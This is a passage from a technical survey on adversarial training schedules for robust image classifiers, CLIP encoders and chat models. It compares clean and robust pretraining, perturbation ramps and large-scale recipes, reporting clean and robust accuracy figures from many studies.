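Both values are based on measurements. The ramp starts just after epoch 11 because validation accuracy reached 90% of its final value at that epoch in clean fine-tuning of Swin on Aircraft, the hardest case. The limit stays below its target until around epoch 37 because the average delay with a fixed limit ended then.

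Averaged over the six networks, the results at 4/255 were as follows. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under a ten-step attack.

| Dataset | Fixed limit | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 65.4%, 43.0% | 81.0%, 48.9% |
| CUB-200 | 47.2%, 23.6% | 77.4%, 34.6% |
| Stanford Dogs | 46.0%, 18.8% | 70.8%, 21.5% |
| Stanford Cars | 25.7%, 14.2% | 82.4%, 45.3% |
| Aircraft | 6.4%, 3.5% | 69.2%, 29.8% |

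With the ramp, clean accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, and robust accuracy rose in 21. The nine exceptions were all on Caltech256, CUB-200 or Dogs, where a fixed limit had failed less badly. At 8/255, robust accuracy was higher with the ramp in 27 of the 30 combinations.

The ramp also raised robust accuracy for the CLIP transformer that Hua and colleagues used. On Caltech256 at 8/255, accuracy was 7.3% with a fixed limit and 33.7% with the ramp, which is close to the 36.7% they got from a robust pretrained ViT.

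Ngnawé and colleagues ran AutoAttack on Swin for Cars and Aircraft, and robust accuracy with the ramp was at most 1.2 points lower than under the ten-step attack, so these gains don't come from a weak test. Robust overfitting can't explain the difference between the schedules either, because it was negligible.

The ramp made little difference when the classes were already in the pretraining data. Imagenette consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories, all included in Swin's pretraining data. At 4/255, Swin's robust accuracy on Imagenette was 85.1% with a fixed limit and 85.5% with the ramp. This suggests that the delay comes from learning a new and difficult task under attack, and that clean pretrained weights are not in themselves a bad starting point.

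### Averaging over the perturbation limit

Ngnawé and colleagues also propose a measure called expected robustness, the average accuracy over all limits from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon} \mathrm{Acc}_e \, de.$$

For a target of 4/255 they approximate it from five measurements,

$$\frac14\left(\frac{A_0}{2} + A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + \frac{A_4}{2}\right),$$

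where $A_i$ is the accuracy at a limit of $i/255$. For Swin on Aircraft with the ramp, $A_0$ is 73.8% and $A_4$ is 32.0%. The full average is 53.75%, close to their midpoint of 52.9%, so accuracy falls at a fairly even rate as the limit grows.

The ramp improved this average in all 30 combinations at both targets, but part of that improvement comes from higher clean accuracy. For ConvNeXt on Dogs at 4/255, the ramp raised clean accuracy from 68.9% to 78.4% and lowered robust accuracy from 31.6% to 26.3%, yet expected robustness rose from 50.6% to 53.2%.

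Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the threat. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the average is realistic because many inputs are unaltered or only slightly altered. But an attacker who can make changes of 4/255 has no reason to stop at 1/255, and the ConvNeXt trained at a fixed limit is better against that attacker. The average is more useful when the size of a likely attack is unknown.

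### Abrupt switches and steep ramps

An abrupt switch often failed completely in these experiments. The table shows the results for Swin on Cars when Ngnawé and colleagues varied the two hinges. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at the target limit.

| Limit starts to rise ($T_1$) | Full limit from ($T_2$) | Target 4/255 | Target 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed) | 60.2%, 31.9% | 6.5%, 3.2% |
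| 0 | 12 | 67.7%, 40.2% | 36.2%, 10.5% |
| 5 | 5 (abrupt) | 64.2%, 29.5% | 4.2%, 2.4% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1%, 48.6% | 74.8%, 26.0% |
| 12 | 12 (abrupt) | 1.9%, 1.4% | 1.3%, 1.3% |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0%, 47.3% | 78.1%, 26.6% |
| 12 | 37 (default) | 84.7%, 43.2% | 78.0%, 23.5% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8%, 35.8% | 81.1%, 16.6% |
| 25 | 25 (abrupt) | 0.8%, 0.8% | 0.8%, 0.8% |

Random guessing among 196 car models would give about 0.5% accuracy, so the switches at epochs 12 and 25 destroyed nearly everything the network had learned, and it did not recover. At 4/255, switching at epoch 5 did about as well as using a fixed limit, but at 8/255 it failed. On CIFAR-10, Gupta and colleagues switched abruptly after more than half of training without this collapse.

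A low learning rate can't be the reason here, though it might explain why late switches hurt results in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. The learning rate follows a cosine curve and, ignoring the initial warm-up, is still at 86% of its peak at epoch 12. The network had also learned the task by then, since clean fine-tuning works within a few epochs.

Dataset size is a better explanation. A network can relearn features damaged by a sudden switch on CIFAR-10, because 50,000 images in ten broad classes are enough for adversarial training from random weights. The Cars training set has only 6,922 images, or about 35 per class, and telling such similar classes apart depends on features from pretraining, as Liu and colleagues' runs from random weights on birds and dogs show. The network also has little time to relearn features. After a switch at epoch 12, it trains on about 263,000 adversarial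 images, compared with about 3.5 million in Gupta and colleagues' staged run.

This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiments also differ in architecture and optimizer, and the collapse was tested on only one network and dataset. Jeddi and colleagues switched abruptly without trouble by starting with a very low learning rate. Trying the same low rate on Cars would show whether the collapse is caused by the sudden change of images or by the size of the weight updates.

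At a limit of 4/255, starting the ramp at epoch 5 and reaching the full limit at epoch 25 gave 5.4 points more robust accuracy than the default ramp, but 3.6 points less clean accuracy. Extending the ramp to the last epoch raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. The hinges (the epochs where the ramp starts and ends) therefore set the balance between clean and robust accuracy, and the right values depend on which the user needs more.

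Another experiment separates the order of the limits from their average size. Instead of raising the limit steadily, Ngnawé and colleagues drew it at random between zero and the target in each epoch. The expected limit is then half the target, which by the formula above is also the default ramp's average over its 50 epochs. Yet for Swin on Aircraft at 4/255, random limits gave 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy, against 73.8% and 32.0% with the ramp. So the ramp's benefit depends on the weak attacks coming first, not only on the attack being weaker on average.

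An automatic version trains on clean images until validation accuracy levels off (with a tolerance of 2% and a patience of five epochs), then raises the limit linearly until the end of training. On Swin and ConvNeXt it avoided the failures of a fixed limit, but at 4/255 its robust accuracy was 2 to 7 points below the default ramp's. One would expect this gap from the table, since the automatic ramp reaches the full limit only as training ends.

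### What robust pretraining still adds

Ramping up the perturbation size well can make fine-tuning from a clean pretrained model work, but the results don't always match those from a robust one. Ngnawé and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with adversarially pretrained networks. These are the results for Swin on Aircraft at a perturbation size of 4/255.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
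|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Fixed limit | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Clean | Ramp | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| Robust | Fixed limit | 74.0% | 56.5% |
| Robust | Ramp | 77.2% | 49.9% |

The ramp closes almost the whole gap in clean accuracy but leaves a gap of 24.5 points in robust accuracy, far more than chance could explain. With a robust start, the ramp raises clean accuracy by 3.2 points but lowers robust accuracy by 6.6. The network can learn the task at the full limit from this start, and the epochs at lower limits probably let some of the robustness from pretraining fade.

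One result contradicts the claim that robust pretraining is necessary. On Cars at 4/255, the CLIP version of ConvNeXt reached 90.9% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy with the ramp, while an adversarially pretrained ConvNeXt reached 86.1% and 68.4% with a fixed limit. CLIP's training data are far larger than ImageNet and may well include many photographs of cars with captions naming the model. Starting from a robust model still gave higher robust accuracy on the other two datasets, by 11 points on Aircraft and 14 on Caltech256.

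Tuning may account for part of the difference between schedules. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by clean accuracy under the fixed limit, then reused them for the ramp. That should favour the fixed limit. But each search was limited to 30 minutes and used a method that stops weak runs early. When a run takes 25 epochs to start learning, its early results are a poor guide to its final performance, so the search may have discarded good settings.

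A well-tuned fixed limit might fail less often than the experiments by Ngnawé and colleagues suggest. Both they and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a clean-pretrained ResNet-50 on CUB-200 at 8/255. With a fixed limit, Liu and colleagues got 53.3% clean and 19.7% robust accuracy after a grid search, while Ngnawé and colleagues got 30.9% and 8.3%. Their ramp raised clean accuracy to 59.5% but robust accuracy only to 8.7%. The results on Dogs and Caltech256 follow the same pattern. Tuning doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two groups used different training recipes and somewhat different attacks, and Liu and colleagues had more training images. A ramp with its own tuned settings might also do better.

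### A benchmark of 1,440 configurations

In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025) separately tuned 1,440 configurations, covering every combination of 40 pretrained networks, two loss functions, three ways of fine-tuning and six small datasets. Each configuration got 140 minutes of hyper-parameter search, with separate learning rates for the pretrained layers and the new last layer. They fixed the perturbation limit in training at 4/255. Heuillet and Ngnawé worked on both this study and the one on ramps.

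The first loss is the usual adversarial one. The other, TRADES, adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for changing the prediction when the image is perturbed:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

Here KL measures the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and Heuillet and colleagues set $\beta = 1$.

When all the weights were fine-tuned for 50 epochs, the best configuration was a ConvNeXt-Base with clean pretraining and the TRADES loss. The best robust pretrained network ranked ninth out of 80. Clean pretraining may not fully explain this gap, because the top network was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger dataset than the ImageNet-1k used for all the robust networks.

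The full rankings allow a fairer comparison because they include five architectures with both clean and robust pretraining on ImageNet-1k. The table gives each architecture's average accuracy over the six datasets and five kinds of test, with the clean start first and the robust start second.

| Architecture | Usual adversarial loss | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 48.0%, 45.9% | 54.7%, 55.4% |
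| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 47.3%, 35.4% | 52.0%, 49.0% |
| ViT-Base | 37.7%, 25.8% | 41.7%, 30.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 26.3%, 39.3% | 29.6%, 32.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 28.0%, 37.2% | 22.9%, 44.0% |

Clean and robust pretraining each won five of the ten comparisons. The overall winner, a ConvNeXt-Base pretrained on ImageNet-22k, averaged 66.0%, about 11 points higher than with ImageNet-1k. This difference is much larger than the one between clean and robust pretraining. Robust pretraining on ImageNet-22k might combine both advantages, but the benchmark contains no such model.

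Robust pretraining did best when fine-tuning was short. With five epochs, robust pretrained networks took the top four places, and when only the last layer was trainable they took the top three. The five-epoch runs were extremely short, though. Heuillet and colleagues used batches of 1,042 images, so five epochs on their flower dataset, which has 1,020 training images, meant only five weight updates. Robust pretraining does better in this setting because a clean pretrained network has no time to become robust, but no configuration averaged more than 26%, so neither starting point produced a very useful model.

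Clean starts do well here at a fixed limit of 4/255, even though the same limit caused many failures for Ngnawé and colleagues. One possible reason is that the measures differ. Heuillet and colleagues average accuracy over five tests, only one of which uses the kind of limit applied in training. The other four use clean images, images with ordinary damage such as blur, and attacks that limit the perturbation in two other ways. A clean start could therefore lose robust accuracy at 4/255 and still have the higher average, just as the ramp can still come out ahead on expected robustness.

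TRADES also includes a clean loss in every epoch. This may give some of the same benefit as a clean phase at the start, because the network can learn the new task even while the attack is at full strength. It can't fully explain the results, since clean starts also won three of the five comparisons that used the usual loss. The longer search and the easier datasets, such as Caltech101, probably help as well. No one seems to have tested the two-hinge ramp with TRADES, which would show how much their benefits overlap.

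Liu and colleagues and Hua and colleagues, who found a larger advantage for robust pretraining, used a perturbation limit of 8/255 and mainly measured robust accuracy at that limit. Both choices favour a robust start, because a larger limit makes the new task harder to learn under attack and robust accuracy does not reflect better results on clean images.

### Results from 2026

Later work has looked for ways to preserve what a clean-pretrained network has learned. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) concerns networks that recognise where a photograph was taken by finding a matching image. After three epochs, plain adversarial training had reduced the share of clean images with a correct top match by 9.5 percentage points for one network and 6.9 for another. The paper's method, ARAFT, reduced it by 2.2 and 1.4 points.

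Which method is better again depends on how much clean accuracy the user can give up. If the limit is five points, ARAFT reaches robust scores of 47.3% and 55.3%, while plain adversarial training has no checkpoint within that limit. Plain training eventually becomes more robust, with peaks of 56.1% and 58.3%, but it overtakes ARAFT only after losing 13 to 14 points of clean accuracy.

For CLIP, the training objective can matter as well as the schedule. The standard approach fine-tunes CLIP adversarially on labelled images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) instead keeps CLIP's original task, matching web images with their captions, and makes the images adversarial. With perturbations limited to 1/255, this gave an average robust accuracy of 35.6%, significantly higher than the standard approach, and adding terms that constrain the network's features and outputs raised it to 38.4%. The earlier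 studies used much larger limits, so these results are weak evidence of how CLIP would perform at 4/255 or 8/255.

The case for robust pretraining is simplest when the weights can't change afterwards, because no later training can remove the weaknesses that clean training leaves behind. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified one-layer transformer that learns a new task from labelled examples in its input, without updating its weights. After adversarial pretraining, the model can approach the best possible robust accuracy on each new task from clean examples alone.

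## Large image and language models: clean or adversarial pretraining

The groups that build the largest robust models control all of training, so they can choose a schedule for pretraining. This choice greatly affects how much compute they need, because pretraining processes by far the most images. Their recipes differ, and very few published comparisons change only the schedule.

### Clean and random starting weights on ImageNet

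Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained six networks on ImageNet for 50 epochs against a two-step attack at 4/255, starting either from random weights or from weights fully trained on clean ImageNet images. The clean start therefore added no new data.

The networks were small versions of ConvNeXt, ViT and isotropic ConvNeXt, a design halfway between the other two. Each came with and without a convolutional stem, which uses a few small convolutions in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

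| Network | Random start | Clean start |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0%, 37.1% | 69.4%, 41.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 64.2%, 37.6% | 69.1%, 42.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5%, 31.7% | 68.0%, 38.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | 62.1%, 33.5% | 69.5%, 41.8% |
| ViT-S | 61.5%, 31.8% | 66.8%, 39.1% |
| ViT-S with stem | 62.8%, 34.4% | 71.2%, 44.3% |

The clean start raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points. With 5,000 test images, the standard error of each difference is about 1 point. On CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li found almost no difference in robust accuracy between the two starts. Singh and colleagues think a clean start helps on ImageNet because adversarial training is so hard to optimise there that some runs fail completely, and a low clean loss makes the early epochs easier.

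The two arms had the same data and the same number of adversarial epochs, but the arm that started from clean weights used more total computation because of its clean pretraining. With a two-step attack, 50 adversarial epochs take as many passes through the network as 150 clean epochs. No clean weights existed for the networks with a stem, so Singh and colleagues reused the weights of the matching network without a stem and trained for another 100 clean epochs. Those 100 epochs used as much computation as about 33 adversarial epochs.

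The extra computation matters because 50 epochs from random weights seem to be too few. Debenedetti and colleagues trained the same ConvNeXt-T from random weights for 110 epochs with a one-step attack, which takes about as many passes as 220 clean epochs. It reached 71.6% clean and 44.4% robust accuracy, more than the clean-started ConvNeXt-T in the table. Their ViT-S reached 37.9% robust accuracy, 6.1 points above the random start in the table and only 1.2 below the clean start. Their recipe also differed in other ways, including that they gradually raised the perturbation limit. Still, much of the gap in the table might disappear if the random-start networks trained for longer.

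A clean start has another advantage that longer training may not fully replace. Heavy data augmentation is standard in clean training but can make adversarial training from random weights collapse, as Debenedetti and colleagues found with ConvNeXt-T and Singh and colleagues also found. Training from clean weights worked, and the augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%. The best augmentation setting therefore depends on the schedule, and a comparison that fixes the augmentation in advance may favour one of the two starts. A larger model and longer training can also prevent the collapse, since another group trained a much larger ViT-B with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs without a clean start.

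Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k collection gave no further benefit. In the benchmark of small fine-tuning datasets, by contrast, extra pretraining data added about 11 points. ImageNet has 1.28 million images, so adversarial training on it may already provide most of what a larger clean dataset would add.

Singh and colleagues also raised the perturbation limit in stages, training networks at 4/255 and then for 25 more epochs at 8/255. Their ConvNeXt-B reached 71.7% clean accuracy and 33.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 69.2% and 28.7% for the best earlier model, a transformer trained at 8/255 from the start. Most of that lead probably comes from the better network. Before the extra 25 epochs, the ConvNeXt-B already had 75.9% clean accuracy and 30.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, so the final stage raised robust accuracy by about 3 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4.

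### Schedules on the RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of robust image classifiers that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It also offers most of the ranked models for download, and the newest downloadable ImageNet models date from 2024. The models below are the best of the downloadable ImageNet models from each of three training recipes, tested at 4/255.

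| Model | Schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIR, Swin-L | Adversarial pretraining without labels, then fine-tuning | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues, Swin-L | Adversarial training from random weights | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Singh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-L with stem | Clean training, then adversarial training | 77.00% | 57.70% |

The top two models are effectively tied. Four models rank between them and the ConvNeXt-L of Singh and colleagues, but three of those were made by modifying or combining networks after training, so they add little evidence about schedules.

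Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, also trained a ConvNeXt-L, which allows a closer comparison with Singh and colleagues. The model scored 58.5%, less than 1 point above the clean-started version. Not counting the clean pretraining, adversarial training took about three times as much computation from random weights as from cleanly pretrained ones, according to Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

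The smaller ConvNeXt-B follows the same pattern. From random weights, 300 epochs with a three-step attack gave 76.0% clean and 55.8% robust accuracy. From clean weights, 50 epochs with a two-step attack gave 75.6% and 54.3%. Measured in passes through the network, the adversarial training was equivalent to 1,200 clean epochs from random weights and 150 from clean weights. Even if the clean pretraining had taken 300 epochs, the total for the clean start would be 450. Singh and colleagues trained a version with a stem for 250 epochs against a three-step attack and reached 56.3% robust accuracy, which is not clearly better than the random start. On ImageNet, then, a clean start seems to reach nearly the same robustness much sooner, but its advantage shrinks as the adversarial phase gets longer.

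Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, use adversarial examples from the start but not the usual classification task. Their method hides 75% of the patches in an image and perturbs the visible ones so as to make the network reconstruct the picture badly. The network then learns to recover the clean image. Its loss is

$$\|x - x_{\text{re}}\|^2 + \lambda\, I(x+\delta,\, z),$$

up to a constant factor in the squared error, where $x_{\text{re}}$ is the reconstruction and $z$ the network's internal representation. The term $I(x+\delta, z)$ is the mutual information between the perturbed image and the representation, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Penalising it should push the network to discard details of the perturbation. The part of the network that is kept afterwards processes only a quarter of each image, which makes the attack much cheaper than in ordinary adversarial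 training.

Xu and colleagues chose adversarial pretraining partly because clean pretraining had given inconsistent results. They cite one case in which clean pretraining on ImageNet-21k did no better than random weights and others in which starting from CLIP made results worse. But the leaderboard can't show whether their schedule is better than starting with clean pretraining, since the leading entries also differ in architecture, augmentation and training length.

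Leaderboard models have also come to use more data. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet-28-10 that Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained on downsampled ImageNet has 54.9% robust accuracy. The same architecture reaches 67.3% when trained with images from a generative model. This difference is larger than almost any produced by changing the schedule.

### Adversarial training on a billion images

Wang and colleagues took this much further with AdvXL, a recipe for training on up to 1.3 billion web images. Both main stages are adversarial. The long first stage uses small images and a weak attack, and the short second stage uses full-size images and three-step PGD. A billion-parameter ViT-g reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The best previous robust accuracy was 59.6%, from the Swin-L of Liu, Dong and colleagues, which was trained with about a twelfth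 of the computation.

The recipe is based on experiments with a smaller ViT-B trained only on ImageNet. The experiments varied the number of attack steps in one stage at a time and measured robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD.

| Steps in first stage | Steps in second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |
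| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |

Extra attack steps in the first stage did not improve robustness and slightly lowered clean accuracy. In the second stage, they added about 2 points of robustness. This is good evidence, at ImageNet scale and with the data held fixed, that early attacks can be weak if later ones are strong. However, Wang and colleagues always used at least one attack step in the first stage, so they did not test a clean first stage.

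The second stage mattered much more than these differences suggest. Without it, the ViT-B had 68.5% clean and 39.3% robust accuracy. A second stage with a one-step attack raised robust accuracy to 50.6%. So most of the gain came from full-size images and further training, and relatively little from a stronger attack. Using the same computation for a longer first stage was significantly less effective.

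A clean first stage would save a great deal. The ViT-g saw 5.12 billion images at 84 pixels across with a two-step attack, then 38.4 million at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336 pixels with three-step attacks. If computation grows with the number of pixels and each attack step adds one pair of passes, the three parts are in the ratio

$$5120\cdot 84^2\cdot 3 \;:\; 38.4\cdot 224^2\cdot 4 \;:\; 6.4\cdot 336^2\cdot 4 \;\approx\; 108 : 7.7 : 2.9.$$

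About 91% of the computation goes into the first part, and two thirds of that is for the attack. Clean pretraining would therefore cut the total computation by about 60%, or by more for someone who downloads a clean model. It would be much better at this scale if the short adversarial stages could make up the lost robustness, but those stages contain less than 1% of the images, so they might well be too short.

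The gains from scale are easier to establish than any effect of the schedule. Wang and colleagues trained a ViT-L on ImageNet-1K alone and then with the larger ImageNet-21K, keeping the number of images seen and the computation the same. Robust accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.1%. It reached 58.3% when they also trained for longer, and 62.2% with 400 million web images and even longer training, but only the first gain can be attributed to the data alone.

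In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) raised the record slightly, to 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, using synthetic images. The loss oscillated during training, which led to a form of overfitting that they had to counteract. Training at this scale can still overfit, even though more data had almost removed robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.

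### Robust CLIP models

CLIP can classify images it wasn't specifically trained to classify by comparing each one with short descriptions of the classes. Most attempts to make it robust start with the cleanly trained model and briefly train its image encoder on adversarial examples. Two widely used methods, TeCoA and FARE, do this on ImageNet. TeCoA trains the encoder to match adversarial images with the correct class names, while FARE trains it to keep the features of adversarial images close to those the original CLIP gives the clean images.

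Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead trained an image encoder, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start. Training used 5.12 billion web images in the first stage, 512 million in the second and 128 million in the third. The images grew from 112 to 336 pixels across, and the attack from two steps to four. The attack's limit was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. By the same estimate as for AdvXL, the image encoder needed about 3.5 times the computation of clean training on the same images.

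ΔCLIP and AdvXL both train the image encoder to match a frozen text encoder that had only clean training. So even these recipes, which are the closest to a pure joint schedule, rely partly on clean training.

The table compares ΔCLIP with the 4/255 versions of TeCoA and FARE and with OpenAI's clean CLIP model. None of the models was trained on the test datasets, apart from ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255 under the two self-adjusting PGD attacks from AutoAttack.

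| Test images | Clean CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6%, 0% | 74.9%, 42.5% | 70.8%, 35.4% | 74.8%, 60.0% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 71.7%, 0% | 39.6%, 13.1% | 43.9%, 9.7% | 63.3%, 42.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4%, 0% | 37.8%, 8.5% | 63.8%, 12.7% | 91.7%, 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9%, 0% | 78.4%, 29.7% | 76.3%, 27.2% | 95.1%, 68.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61.4%, 0% | 22.5%, 6.5% | 18.2%, 11.1% | 37.8%, 5.0% |

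ΔCLIP is far more robust on every dataset here except EuroSAT, and it keeps much more clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that TeCoA and FARE overfit to ImageNet. TeCoA's results fit this, since it lost less than 2 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet but more than 30 on ObjectNet and Cars.

We can't tell from these results how much of the advantage comes from the schedule, because the models differ in almost every other way too. ΔCLIP is a larger network than TeCoA and FARE, takes larger images, and was trained on adversarial versions of billions of varied images, while their adversarial training used only ImageNet. The clean data differ too. On Cars, an ordinary CLIP model trained on the public LAION collection has 89.6% clean accuracy, about 10 points more than OpenAI's, so the choice of web data alone can account for much of ΔCLIP's lead over clean CLIP.

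*Finetune Like You Pretrain* helps to separate the effect of the schedule from that of the data. Its method, AdvFLYP, starts with clean CLIP, as TeCoA and FARE do, but fine-tunes it on one million image-caption pairs sampled from LAION. This sample is about the size of ImageNet but contains a different type of data. The training task differs too, because AdvFLYP keeps CLIP's caption matching. Each image's loss depends on the other images in the batch, so the attack works on the whole batch at once.

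AdvFLYP was more robust than the methods that fine-tune on ImageNet, and adding more web pairs steadily improved it. At least part of the weakness of TeCoA and FARE therefore comes from fine-tuning on ImageNet class labels rather than from starting with a clean model. The AdvFLYP results can't show whether a clean start would match ΔCLIP, because AdvFLYP uses thousands of times fewer adversarial images and a perturbation limit of 1/255. A fair test would continue training a clean CLIP model on adversarial versions of the ΔCLIP data and give both schedules the same total computation. No one seems to have run this test, probably because it would cost so much.

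### Chat models that take images

Wang and colleagues also used their encoder, ΔCLIP, in LLaVA, a chat model that joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model and answers questions about pictures. LLaVA's ordinary training, called instruction tuning, uses clean images and leaves the encoder frozen. On a standard set of questions, accuracy with ΔCLIP was 74.8% on clean images and 59.6% under attack at 4/255, compared with 71.5% and 0.3% with OpenAI's CLIP and 66.4% and 30.5% with FARE. Clean training after adversarial training did little harm here, as the purification theory predicts for a frozen encoder.

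They then made the instruction tuning adversarial too, perturbing images to make the model predict the wrong next word. When they started from ΔCLIP and trained with a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy under attack at that limit rose from 41.1% to 52.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.5%. When they started from clean CLIP, the same kind of training produced a model they describe as completely crashed.

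They take the crash as a sign that adversarial pretraining is important. The crash resembles the failures that Ngnawé and colleagues saw, many of which they fixed by increasing the attack strength gradually. The settings may also have made the crash more likely. The language model trained only through LoRA, and the image encoder's learning rate was one twentieth of the base rate, so the encoder may have adapted too slowly to a full-strength attack. Training from a clean start might have worked with a gradual attack or a higher encoder learning rate.

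In another test, the attacker tried to make the chat model write a particular sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. At 4/255, the attack never succeeded against any robust version. At 16/255, it succeeded 65.0% of the time against FARE, 26.7% against TeCoA and 3.3% against the ΔCLIP model after adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255. Each figure comes from only 60 attempts. A model can also pass this test by giving irrelevant answers, which the TeCoA version often did.

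### Language models

Adversarial training is harder to define for text than for images, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a whole word or character. Researchers therefore often perturb the vectors that represent words inside the model. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, did this during pretraining, with ordinary pretraining first and adversarial pretraining afterwards. Adversarial training of chat models normally starts even later, after pretraining is complete.

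This common practice is weak evidence that clean training should come first. Pretraining a language model is already expensive, and attacking every batch would multiply the cost, so developers have a reason to delay adversarial training whether or not the delay gives a better model. There seems to be no controlled comparison of the same language model trained on the same text with equal computation, once with adversarial examples throughout and once with them only after a clean phase.

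Developers also debate when to add safety data to pretraining, such as example refusals of harmful requests or harmful web pages rewritten with warnings. The main reasons to delay adversarial examples don't apply to this data. Adversarial examples take extra computation to make and may stop working as the model's weights change, whereas safety data is fixed text that takes no more computation to process than other text of the same length. A finding that safety data works best early would therefore be weak evidence about when to start adversarial training.

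de Sá, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *LANE*, studied the timing of another kind of difficult text. They train language models to tell whether a marked word has the same meaning in two sentences. The models often ignore the mark and judge by the rest of the sentence. LANE therefore adds pairs in which both sentences are identical but a different word is marked in each, for example "sound" in one copy of "Sound carries well over water" and "carries" in the other. The correct answer is that the meanings differ, and the model can find it only by paying attention to the marked words.

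These pairs are called hard negatives. de Sá and colleagues leave them out during a warm-up phase, then raise the chance of using one by a fixed amount each epoch. They report that this schedule prevented an early collapse and gave better results overall than adding the pairs too early or at a constant rate. They suggest that a model trained on hard pairs too soon may fit a narrow set of difficult comparisons before it has learned generally useful features.

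The result resembles those for image models that fail when training uses a full-strength attack from the first step. However, LANE picks the other word at random instead of searching for the one that would fool the model most. Its schedule changes how often hard pairs appear but keeps their difficulty about the same, which is closer to changing the batch mixture for an image model than to raising the perturbation limit. LANE also starts from language models that have already finished ordinary pretraining. It supports learning an easier version of a task first, but it doesn't test whether clean pretraining makes a language model more or less robust to attack.

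## A grid experiment on shared and separate settings for the two phases

Most experiments on schedules fix the learning rate, momentum and batch size, or tune them for one schedule and reuse them for another. In *Exploring the Trade-offs to Train Robust Neural Models* (2022), Mendes described which schedule to choose and whether a joint search is needed as open questions. Mendes also noted that researchers chose most settings by their results in clean training, without evidence that the same values suit adversarial training.

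A small trial in that survey shows how much the attack's step size can matter. Mendes trained a five-layer network on MNIST digits against twenty-step PGD, with a perturbation limit of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy was 96.9% with a step size of 0.01 but 79.9% with 0.001, for about the same training time. If the attack starts from the clean image, twenty steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.02, so the second network trained against a much weaker attack than the 0.1 limit suggests.

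Mendes and colleagues then studied the settings in a much larger experiment, which they published in 2023 and revised for a workshop in 2024.

### The grid

The grid experiment used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 on SVHN and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Gupta and colleagues had found that starting with clean training reduces computation and gives similar accuracy, so most settings in the grid use a staged schedule, with a clean phase before the adversarial one.

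| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate in each phase | 0.1, 0.01 |
| Momentum in each phase | 0.9, 0.99 for ResNet-50; 0, 0.9 for the others |
| Batch size in each phase | 256, 512 for ResNet-50; 128, 256 for the others |
| PGD step size | 0.01, 0.001 |
| Share of training given to the adversarial phase | 0%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 100% |
| Share of adversarial examples in each batch of that phase | 30%, 50%, 70%, 100% |

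The learning rate, momentum and batch size each count twice, once per phase, bringing the total to nine hyper-parameters. The batch share is included because *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues, 2019) found that it affects the result.

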